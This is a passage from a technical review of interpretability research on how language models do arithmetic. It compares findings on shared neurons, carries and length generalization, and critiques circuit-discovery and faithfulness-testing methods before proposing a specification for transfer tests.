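De Varda and colleagues found that models were more likely to solve a problem written in words when they used the numeric circuit. This finding is closer to Naganna and colleagues' conclusion than you would expect from the overlaps of 0.069 to 0.145. Much of the remaining difference could come from what each study varied and measured.

The most obvious difference is how the prompts express numbers. To add "forty-four" and "twenty-two", a model first has to assemble each number from several pieces of text. Python code and typical word problems, such as the ones about cookies, normally use digits. Naganna and colleagues therefore mainly changed the text around the numbers, whereas de Varda and colleagues changed how the numbers were written.

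Part of the low overlap might also reflect how the model writes its answer, even if it adds the numbers in the same way. Naganna and colleagues looked for answers from 0 to 999, which Llama 3 can write as a single token, so a neuron that favours 66 is useful in every format. De Varda and colleagues don't specify whether the models had to answer in words, but the solved example in the same format suggests that they did. If so, Llama has to produce both digits of "66" at once, but only the tens when it starts writing "sixty-six". A neuron that favours numbers ending in 6 would be important at the last position of the numeric prompt but not yet at the last position of the English one.

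In Lan and Barez's study of counting, GPT-2 small's circuit for digits also worked on number words, which is some evidence that the two can share a circuit. But the words only went up to twenty, so the model didn't have to combine tens and units, and it only had to name the next number.

Naganna and colleagues also looked for shared neurons only in correct answers, while de Varda and colleagues included wrong ones. The median model got fewer than 7% of the Italian problems right, so the Italian circuits mostly describe how models arrive at wrong answers. De Varda and colleagues don't report an overlap based only on correct answers, which would be easier to compare with the July study.

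De Varda and colleagues ranked neurons from all layers together, while Naganna and colleagues looked only at later ones. Early layers process the spelling and language of the input, so including them could lower the overlap. The 28 addition neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, which Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes as part of a general-purpose addition module, come after these early layers. In *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, Shomali, Victor and colleagues found that the parameters they associated with mathematics overlapped partly between languages, with the most overlap in the intermediate layers. De Varda and colleagues give only one overlap for the whole network, so their results don't show whether the differences between digits and number words are concentrated in the early layers or continue into the layers that produce the answer.

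## Do the mechanisms extend to other operations and larger numbers?

Rewriting an equation as Python code keeps the calculation the same, but switching to a different operation changes it, so a model may need different neurons even if it collects the two numbers in the same way. The rules of arithmetic are the same for larger numbers, but a mechanism learned on small numbers may not work for them.

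### Neurons that the four operations share

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* reports that roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation in Llama-3-8B are unique to that operation. This probably overstates the difference between operations. The figure seems to come from comparing the circuits in pairs, which gave an average Jaccard overlap of 0.54 (two random sets of the same size would have an overlap below 0.01). At that overlap, about 46% of the neurons in a pair's combined set belong to only one of the two circuits, but about 70% of each circuit is in the other. On average, then, no more than about 30% of an operation's important neurons can be unique to it.

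The shared neurons may be the ones that respond to just one operand. Neuron 10226 in layer 16, for example, fires when one of the numbers being added is small, which could be useful for any operation. A neuron that promotes results between 150 and 180, however, would have to fire for different pairs of numbers in each operation. Nikankin and colleagues don't report which heuristics the shared neurons implement, so this is a guess.

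The three attention heads that bring the two numbers and the operator to the last position belong to the circuits for all four operations. Addition, subtraction and division each need only three more heads to reach a faithfulness of at least 0.96. Multiplication needs 17 more to reach 0.90, and the model is also least accurate on it (84%, compared with 92% to 97% for the others).

*Modular Arithmetic* reports much less sharing between addition and subtraction in the same model. Among the 100 neurons per layer most sensitive to each digit place, the overlap between the two operations was 19% for units, 9.2% for tens and 19.8% for hundreds. The researchers chose neurons whose activation distinguishes one pair of digits from another, such as 7 + 1 from 4 + 3, whereas Nikankin and colleagues chose neurons by their effect on the answer. The neurons that respond to particular digits may therefore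 differ more between operations than the circuits as a whole do.

### Calculating a sum and checking one

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found that four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters mostly don't use the mechanism they add with to detect errors such as "5 + 8 = 16".

The models read short word problems with worked solutions and judged whether each solution was valid. Each problem required adding two single-digit numbers with a two-digit total. Any error was either in the equation or in the final sentence, such as "Jane has 16 apples" after a correct equation.

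The checking mechanism held up well when the wording changed. The researchers wrote eight templates and found a separate circuit for each. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the 53 connections common to all eight circuits almost fully reproduced the model's behaviour on errors in the final sentence. For errors in the equation, the researchers needed 245 connections, each found in at least five of the eight circuits.

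But this mechanism mostly checks whether two written numbers match. It relies on attention heads in the lower and middle layers, which the researchers call consistency heads. Some of them attend strongly from the final answer to the equation's result when the digits agree. If both places contain the same wrong number, the heads don't detect the error. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on pairs of solutions, one with this kind of repeated error and one with no errors. It judged both correctly in only 12.4% of pairs, although it could calculate the right sum every time.

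The model seems to compute the correct sum too late for the check to use it. The circuits that compute the sum lie mainly in higher layers, and linear probes could read it only there. To test this explanation, Bertolazzi and colleagues took the model's layer-22 state at the first digit of the equation's result, where the model is about to predict the second digit, and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 points. The model can evidently use the correct digit if it is available early enough, at least for sums that always begin with 1.

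### What single-token numbers leave untested

Because Nikankin and colleagues required single-token answers, their results stop at about 1,000 in Llama 3 and 520 in GPT-J and Pythia.

The limit excludes most multiplications of numbers up to 300, the range used in the problems. Only about 6% of those pairs have a product under 1,000, and in each of them at least one number is 31 or less. The study therefore can't show how Llama multiplies two larger numbers, such as 45 and 62.

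It also leaves open what happens to range heuristics beyond the tested numbers. A neuron that promotes results between 150 and 180 does not help with a sum near 10,000. Twenty ranges of 30 numbers cover every total up to 600, but totals up to 20,000 would need 667. A model that had learned only the lower ranges should get the size of larger answers wrong, though a rule such as "the result ends in 3" could still give the right last digit. A carrying procedure, by contrast, handles longer numbers by repeating the same step for each additional column.

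Llama 3 also splits numbers longer than three digits into groups of up to three, starting from the left, so the input 4997 becomes "499" and "7", and the output 10003 becomes "100" and "03". A neuron that favours 158 as a complete answer would have to do something different when 158 is only the start of a longer number.

### A sum with a chain of carries

The written method for 4,997 + 5,006 starts from the right:

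| Column | Digits | Carry received | Total | Digit written | Carry passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 6 | 0 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Tens | 9 + 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 + 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | 4 + 5 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The last carry becomes the leading 1, which gives 10,003. A model that added each column correctly but ignored the carries would answer 9,993.

The carry from the units column changes every digit to its left, so the first digit of the answer depends on the last digits of the numbers. This makes the sum hard for a language model, which writes the first digit first. Qwen2.5-3B relies on the same two heads to compare numbers of two, four and eight digits, but the first digits usually decide a comparison.

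### Looking one digit ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models handle carries by looking only one column ahead. Let t be the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, and c_max the largest carry that could enter that column. The model then chooses its estimate of the carry at random from two values, which are usually equal:

⌊t / 10⌋ or ⌊(t + c_max) / 10⌋

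The brackets mean rounding down. With two numbers, c_max is 1, so the values differ only when t is 9. In 4,997 + 5,006, the hundreds digits add up to 9, so the model would have to guess whether the answer starts with 9 or 10.

Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit per token, were tested on sums of three-digit numbers. When the models were about to write the hundreds digit, probes could read that digit well and the tens digit less well. The probes identified the units digit less than 24% of the time. On small test sets, the models did worst when the tens digits added up to 9, as the theory predicts.

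The rule matches the models' overall accuracy less closely than a calculation by Baeumel and colleagues suggests. They calculate that the rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, and the models scored between 94.6% and 98.0%. But the calculation treats all 19 possible column sums as equally common. Of the 100 pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9, so guessing randomly in those cases would give an overall accuracy of about 95%. Three of the four scores are higher, which suggests that the models sometimes have information from further to the right.

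Llama-3-8B writes three digits in one token, and the probes could read all three digits of a three-digit answer. To test carries between tokens, the researchers gave the model six-digit numbers, which it splits into two groups of three. It did well when a carry started in the hundreds column, next to the first group. When the carry started in the tens column and passed through the hundreds, accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply, a weakness that studies with single-token answers can't detect.

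### Separate neurons for each digit

*Modular Arithmetic* describes how a model might add several columns at once. For each digit place, the researchers selected neurons that respond to that column's two digits and transferred the neurons' activations from one sum to another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. If the units neurons control only the last digit, moving their activations from the second sum into the first should change the first answer from 578 to 573.

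The table shows how often the model gave the intended mixed answer in additions.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The changes were fairly specific to the intended digit, which supports the idea that neurons partly specialize by column. But the three groups of neurons are large, together containing an average of 60.3% of each layer's neurons in Llama-3-8B. The researchers also chose the selection threshold that worked best for each group, so the rates may be somewhat too high.

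All the numbers and answers in these experiments had three digits, and the main experiments excluded carries. In a separate test, the researchers moved the units activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231. Llama-3-8B shifted mainly towards 572, which has the new last digit without the carry, and much less towards 582, which includes the carry. They conclude that a separate mechanism probably handles carries. If so, the digit neurons alone would turn 4,997 + 5,006 into 9,993 instead of 10,003.

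The evidence also depends on the tokenizer. Gemma-2-9B writes one digit at a time, so it needs only the hundreds digit to begin a three-digit answer. The researchers found no units neurons at that point and almost no tens neurons after layer 31. The hundreds group contained 70% to 90% of the neurons in each layer, so replacing it changed most of the MLP. The successful replacement in Gemma is therefore weak evidence for a separate circuit for each digit.

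### Different circuits for different lengths

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) studied addition in Gemma-2-2B, varying the length of each number from one to eight digits, which gave 64 combinations. Every prompt had three solved examples followed by a problem in the form "a + b =", and Sun didn't separate sums with carries from those without.

For each combination, Sun scored the importance of more than 79,000 connections and compared the rankings. Linking combinations with a rank correlation of at least 0.6 produced roughly five groups:

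- numbers of equal length
- lengths that differ by one digit
- a longer first number
- a longer second number
- a single-digit second number.

At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 combinations formed one group, so the circuits seem to have a common core.

The model was also usually more accurate when the longer number came first, and for some lengths, swapping the two numbers changed accuracy by more than 20 points. A procedure that lined up the columns correctly would give the same answer in either order.

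Sun interprets the different circuits as a sign that the model doesn't apply one general procedure. The circuits might also differ because the importance scores measure effects on the next token, which in Gemma is probably the first digit of the answer. The model can copy that digit from the longer number in 48,213,907 + 52, but it has to add when both numbers have eight digits. Even a model with a sound procedure might use different connections for these two tasks. Sun acknowledges that different circuits can carry out the same procedure, but regards such duplication as a disadvantage in itself.

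### Training on short numbers and testing on longer ones

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) starts from a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", a rule that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Past answers alone can't show which rule the person was following.

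In their main arithmetic experiment, the researchers fine-tuned small models on sums up to a certain length and then tested them on longer ones. They also tried three ways of giving the models more information about the numbers:

- **Column decoder:** the model receives the digits by column, and a separate component writes the answer from right to left.
- **Number encoding:** periodic features and other signals about each number's value are part of the input, and extra training encourages the model to represent digits and carries.
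- **Column positions:** the model receives a label for the column each digit belongs to.

| Model and longest training numbers | Method | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 6 digits | Ordinary text | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| | Column decoder | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | Ordinary text | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| | Number encoding | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
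| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Ordinary text | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| | Number encoding | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| | Column positions | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | Ordinary text | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| | Number encoding | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

With ordinary text, Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy fell from 94.4% to almost zero when the numbers became one or two digits longer. To look for a cause, the researchers trained linear probes on the model's state just before the answer, using numbers from 0 to 999. The probes identified the last digit of the first number 87.0% of the time and the last digit of the second 98.1% of the time. They identified the last digit of the sum only 12.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

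The model may still have calculated the digit. About half of these sums are below 1,000, and Llama writes those as single tokens, so it must have the last digit by the time it answers. The probe may have missed a nonlinear representation or read the state too early. For the larger sums, the last digit is in a second token, and the model may not have needed it yet.

Number encoding made the sum's last digit easier to read, raising the probe's accuracy to 84.8%, but the model still failed to extend the procedure to much longer numbers.

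### Representing long numbers and adding them

Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers test both whether a model can represent the digits and their positions and whether it can apply the addition procedure to them. Their probes don't fully separate these two abilities.

The column labels raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 0% to 34.2% on numbers three or four digits beyond its training range, even though they contain no information about carries. This suggests that representation is part of the problem. Without the labels, the model must have had trouble lining up the digits.

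In another of their experiments, Qwen3-32B failed to apply the procedure consistently even when they gave it an explicit rule: add the last digits and the carry, record the result, remove those digits and repeat. The model wrote out each step, with its separate thinking mode switched off. Its accuracy fell from 90% on five-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit numbers.

Qwen removed the last digits correctly in more than 99.9% of steps, so it could keep track of long numbers. But it got the new carry right in only 49.4% of steps, about as often as if it had always guessed the same value, and the new answer digit in 14.2%. Only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its written steps, so most of its correct answers didn't come from those steps. For 55,900 + 40,560, for example, the steps led to 100,000, but Qwen then gave the right answer, 96,460.

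A cleaner test would vary length and carries separately. If a model fails on long sums without carries, it probably can't represent or align the digits. If it solves those but fails on sums of the same length with a chain of carries, the problem is its procedure for adding. Baeumel and colleagues' six-digit test made this comparison at one length, and the results suggested that the procedure was the problem. Repeating the test at several lengths while tracking the heuristic neurons would show whether those neurons still contribute once the answer no longer fits in one token.

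## Can the test methods mislead about how general a circuit is?

Rai and colleagues constructed a case in which one circuit scores well on two kinds of prompt even though the model handles them differently.

### One circuit from two mechanisms

One study tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two tasks, adding two numbers and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box (say, medicine in box D and a rose in box C) and then has to name the object in one of them. The researchers searched for a circuit on each task separately, then on a set of 600 prompts, half from each task. Every circuit contained 5% of the model's connections.

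| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two single-task circuits hardly work on each other's prompts (a negative score is worse than the fully ablated baseline), yet the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. The mixed circuit is mostly a combination of the other two, since 28% of its connections belong to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the entity-binding circuit and 2% to neither. The search averages each connection's importance over all the prompts and keeps the highest-scoring connections, so one that matters a lot for only half the prompts can still rank near the top.

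The size of the circuits can also make them look more general. Llama has roughly a million connections, so a circuit with 5% of them has about 50,000. Only 43% of the mixed circuit's connections are also in the addition circuit, but it scores just as well on addition, so the addition circuit evidently includes many connections that it doesn't need for that score.

A circuit found on an uneven mixture of tasks can still reach most of the score of a circuit found on one task alone. Working with GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues mixed prompts from a sequence-copying task with prompts from indirect object identification (IOI), where the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When IOI prompts made up 30% of the data, the circuit found on the mixture reached 88% of the score of a circuit found on IOI alone.

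The search doesn't always merge mechanisms, though. When it used a cruder estimate of each connection's importance on the mixture of addition and entity binding, it found a circuit that scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding. Studies of numbers still face a real risk, because a circuit found on a mixture of digits and number words could score well on both even if the model used a separate route for each.

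### Grouping the prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before looking for circuits. For each prompt, they estimate the importance of every connection and keep the smallest set that accounts for 99% of the total importance. They compress this pattern to 20 numbers and use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar patterns. Then they run the usual circuit search on each group.

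This worked well when the prompts came from different tasks, since every group contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, circuits from the copying groups scored near zero on almost all IOI prompts, as did circuits from the IOI groups on copying prompts. Circuits from random groups worked on both tasks, as the mixed circuit had.

Within a single task, the method was less reliable. Rai and colleagues found seven pairs of prompt variants, none of them arithmetic, in which neither variant's circuit worked on the other. The grouping largely separated the variants in all seven pairs, but the new circuits showed a clear division in only four and a weaker one in a fifth. Random groups also produced a division in two of the seven pairs. For pairs with some transfer between variants, grouping wasn't consistently better than random splitting. They also fixed the number of groups in advance,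 because their automatic criterion split these datasets too finely. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, which seems right.

### Connections that the circuit doesn't contain

A circuit can also look more general than it is if the test includes connections outside the circuit. Suppose a search selects the connection from head 9.1 to MLP 10. Many tests then keep everything that head 9.1 sends, including its connections to components the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's accuracy on their copying task by up to 85 percentage points, compared with keeping only the selected connections. The original test of the year circuit allowed normal input only along the selected connections, so it should largely avoid this problem.

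### Different connections, same computation

Overlap can mislead in the opposite direction. *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, by Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, showed the risk of judging a search method by how closely its circuits match ones found by hand, as researchers often did at the time. On subject-verb agreement, a fast method that usually gave high overlap produced a completely unfaithful circuit until it could use 1,000 connections. Unlike the other methods, it did not rank the connection from the input to MLP 0 highly, and the circuit needs that connection. An overlap score counts its loss the same as the loss of any other connection.

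They also found separate circuits for year spans, price ranges and rising lists of years. The circuits' components overlapped by at least 0.6 and their connections by about 0.4. For circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.4 means that each shares about 57% of its connections with the other. Even so, the circuits worked well on one another's prompts. The price and list circuits, with a component overlap of 0.64, transferred in both directions, whereas the country and category circuits, with a similar overlap, had transferred well in only one.

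Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for dissimilar circuits on purpose. They added a penalty for reusing connections and found two IOI circuits in GPT-2 that shared only 96 of their combined 2,351 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. Each circuit preferred the right name to the wrong one on every prompt. (This is easier than reproducing the model's scores, because there are only two names to choose between.)

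Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has no single mechanism, but some of their results suggest that the circuits have more in common than 4.1% implies. When they removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, even though this left all but 96 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place. Either the second circuit relies heavily on those 96 shared connections or the rest of the model interferes with it. In 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit, but those 11 alone gave over 90% accuracy. However, when the researchers separated the prompts by the order of the names, they found good circuits without the three connections that form the smallest version of this core.

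Chen and colleagues also found that changing only the names in the prompts changed the circuit that a common search method returned. Low overlap between the circuits found for two wordings is therefore weak evidence of a real difference unless it is clearly lower than the overlap between circuits from repeated searches on the same wording.

A test that finds no difference between two mechanisms should be able to detect a difference when there is one. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorized answer after another. In six of these models, direct ablations showed that the two rules used different components. The same tests that had found no real difference between common and rare words detected the difference between these rules.

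### Two sets of heads with nearly the same score

In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) searched for a new set of attention heads for the year-span prompt. Their method splits each activation into the part that comes from a chosen head and the rest, then follows both parts through the network. The new heads scored 0.761, compared with 0.768 for the heads from the original study.

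These scores are raw probability differences, not faithfulness scores. The full model scored 0.817, so the two sets of heads retained about 93% and 94% of its performance. Hsu and colleagues removed only attention heads and kept all 12 MLPs, which do most of the comparing in the year circuit. Any set of heads that passes the start year to those MLPs could score well, so the similar scores are not evidence that GPT-2 has two ways of comparing years.

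The paper doesn't list the new heads, so it is also unclear how much they differ from the original set. The new heads may include most of the original ones, because the method was generally good at recovering circuits found by hand. The scores also can't be converted to faithfulness, because the paper gives −2.095 for a model with every head ablated, and a probability difference can't be lower than −1. The same figure appears in the results for another task, so it may be a copying error.

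### What the counterfactual hides

In the year-span experiments, replacing 1732 with 1701 also weakened the heads' attention to the start year. A component that affects only the strength of attention could therefore appear to carry the year. Using 1760 instead should reduce this problem, but would give a weaker signal because only the answers from 33 to 60 would change from valid to invalid.

Tests of arithmetic circuits have a similar problem. Rai and colleagues replaced sums such as 10 + 50 with unrelated sums such as 27 + 13, while de Varda and colleagues kept the numbers and swapped plus with minus. The first method misses components that respond only to the plus sign, and the second misses components that respond only to the numbers. The two methods could therefore find addition circuits that overlap very little, even if the model always adds in the same way.

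The choice of counterfactual may sometimes matter less. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) examined models trained on protein sequences and reports that this choice affected the circuits' size more than their underlying mechanism. The paper's check, which finds a circuit with one counterfactual and measures its faithfulness with another, would also work for numerical tasks.

### How the ablation changes the task

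Miller, Chughtai and Saunders retested the published IOI circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. The original researchers had reported that the circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2's preference for the right name. They had replaced whole components with average values, except at the token positions where the circuit uses them. Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead and got a median well over 100%. Their scores were lower when they took the replacement values from single counterfactual prompts rather than averages, and also when they ignored token positions.

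Even the order of averaging and dividing changed the circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit for the right name is 4 higher than for the wrong name on one prompt and 0.5 higher on another, while the circuit's differences are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average difference by the model's gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. The real scores varied so much between prompts that the middle half of them could span 50 percentage points.

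The researchers also studied a tiny transformer built from a known program, so they could check the circuits against the right answer. One of its connections carried only token positions, which are the same for every input. The circuit has to include this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but can omit it when the ablation uses counterfactual values, which preserve that information. They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Under zero ablation, for example, the year circuit would also have to include whatever detects that the sentence calls for a later number.

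In a later study by Chen and colleagues, IOI circuits found with the same threshold for keeping a connection averaged 353 connections under counterfactual replacement and 2,195 under zero ablation. But the choice of ablation barely affected one result in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). Its method for finding backup heads, which take over when the main heads fail, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 under four kinds of ablation, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Ablating heads one at a time scored between 0.603 and 0.753. Using two kinds of ablation is a sensible minimum, as Li and Subramani did in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) when they repeated their main experiments with average values instead of zeros.

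### Keeping only the right answers

Researchers often discard prompts that the model gets wrong. This is reasonable when they want to explain how the model succeeds, but it can make a circuit look more widely used than it is. Suppose a model applies its digit circuit to 7% of sums written in Italian words and guesses on the rest. Researchers who keep only the correct answers might conclude that the model uses the digit circuit for Italian sums in general, when it does so for only 7% of them.

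Filtering each format separately changes which problems are compared, too. The Italian set would contain mostly easy sums, while the digit set would also include hard ones.

A circuit can score well on average and still make many errors. Hsu and colleagues tested a circuit for predicting the next variable name in a description of a Python function, using only prompts that the full model answered correctly. The circuit's average logit score was 88% of the model's, but it gave the right name only 57% of the time.

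### A circuit that did better than its model

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the IOI circuit on prompts that should have made it fail. According to the usual account, the circuit finds the names in the sentence, rules out the one that appears twice and outputs the other. The researchers added "Mary was happy" to the middle of the prompt, so that both names appeared twice. In another version, Mary appeared three times.

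| Prompt | Full model's preference for "Mary" (logits) | Circuit's preference | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The test method produced the circuit's success on the new prompts, so accuracy alone would make the circuit seem to generalize far better than it does. In the original prompt, only John appears twice, so the heads that detect repetition need a path only from the second "John". The researchers who found the circuit had left out the corresponding paths from other words. The new prompts also repeat "Mary", but the ablation hid that repetition, so the circuit ruled out John every time. In the full model, some of these heads divided their attention about equally between the two repeated names. Nainani and colleagues call this shortcut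 "S2 Hacking", after their label for the second "John".

A new search showed that GPT-2 reused all the circuit's heads on these prompts, but with 10 additional connections when Mary appeared twice and 20 when she appeared three times. With these connections included, the circuits recovered 77% and 78% of the model's preference, respectively. The original circuit was therefore a poor account of how the model used the heads.

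The year circuit could pass a test in the same way. If a sentence mentioned a second date before the blank, GPT-2 might use that year instead of the start year. A test that allowed normal input only from the start year would keep the second date from affecting the circuit, which would make the circuit look more robust than the full model.

### A specification for a transfer test

A sound test of whether a number circuit carries over to new prompts would work as follows:

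1. **Fix the original circuit first.** List its connections and token positions before running any new prompts, and keep nothing else during the test. Change one feature of the prompt at a time, such as the wording, notation, number range or operation.
2. **Search each kind of prompt separately.** Repeat each search on fresh samples to see how much the circuits vary by chance. If the prompts come from ordinary text, group them before searching and compare the results with random groups.
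3. **Test every circuit on every kind of prompt.** Compare its score with that of the circuit found on those prompts and with random circuits of the same size. Treat a score well above 1 as a failure to match the model.
4. **Vary the counterfactual and the ablation.** Change the numbers and the operation in separate tests, and use at least two kinds of replacement value.
5. **Use the same problems in every format, including those the model gets wrong.** Report right and wrong answers separately, and check whether the circuit gives the model's answer on each prompt.
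6. **Move a signal between formats.** Choose a donor prompt for which copying a finished answer and reusing an input would lead to different results.
7. **Include a known difference.** Run the whole procedure on a model that is known to use two mechanisms, and check that it finds both.
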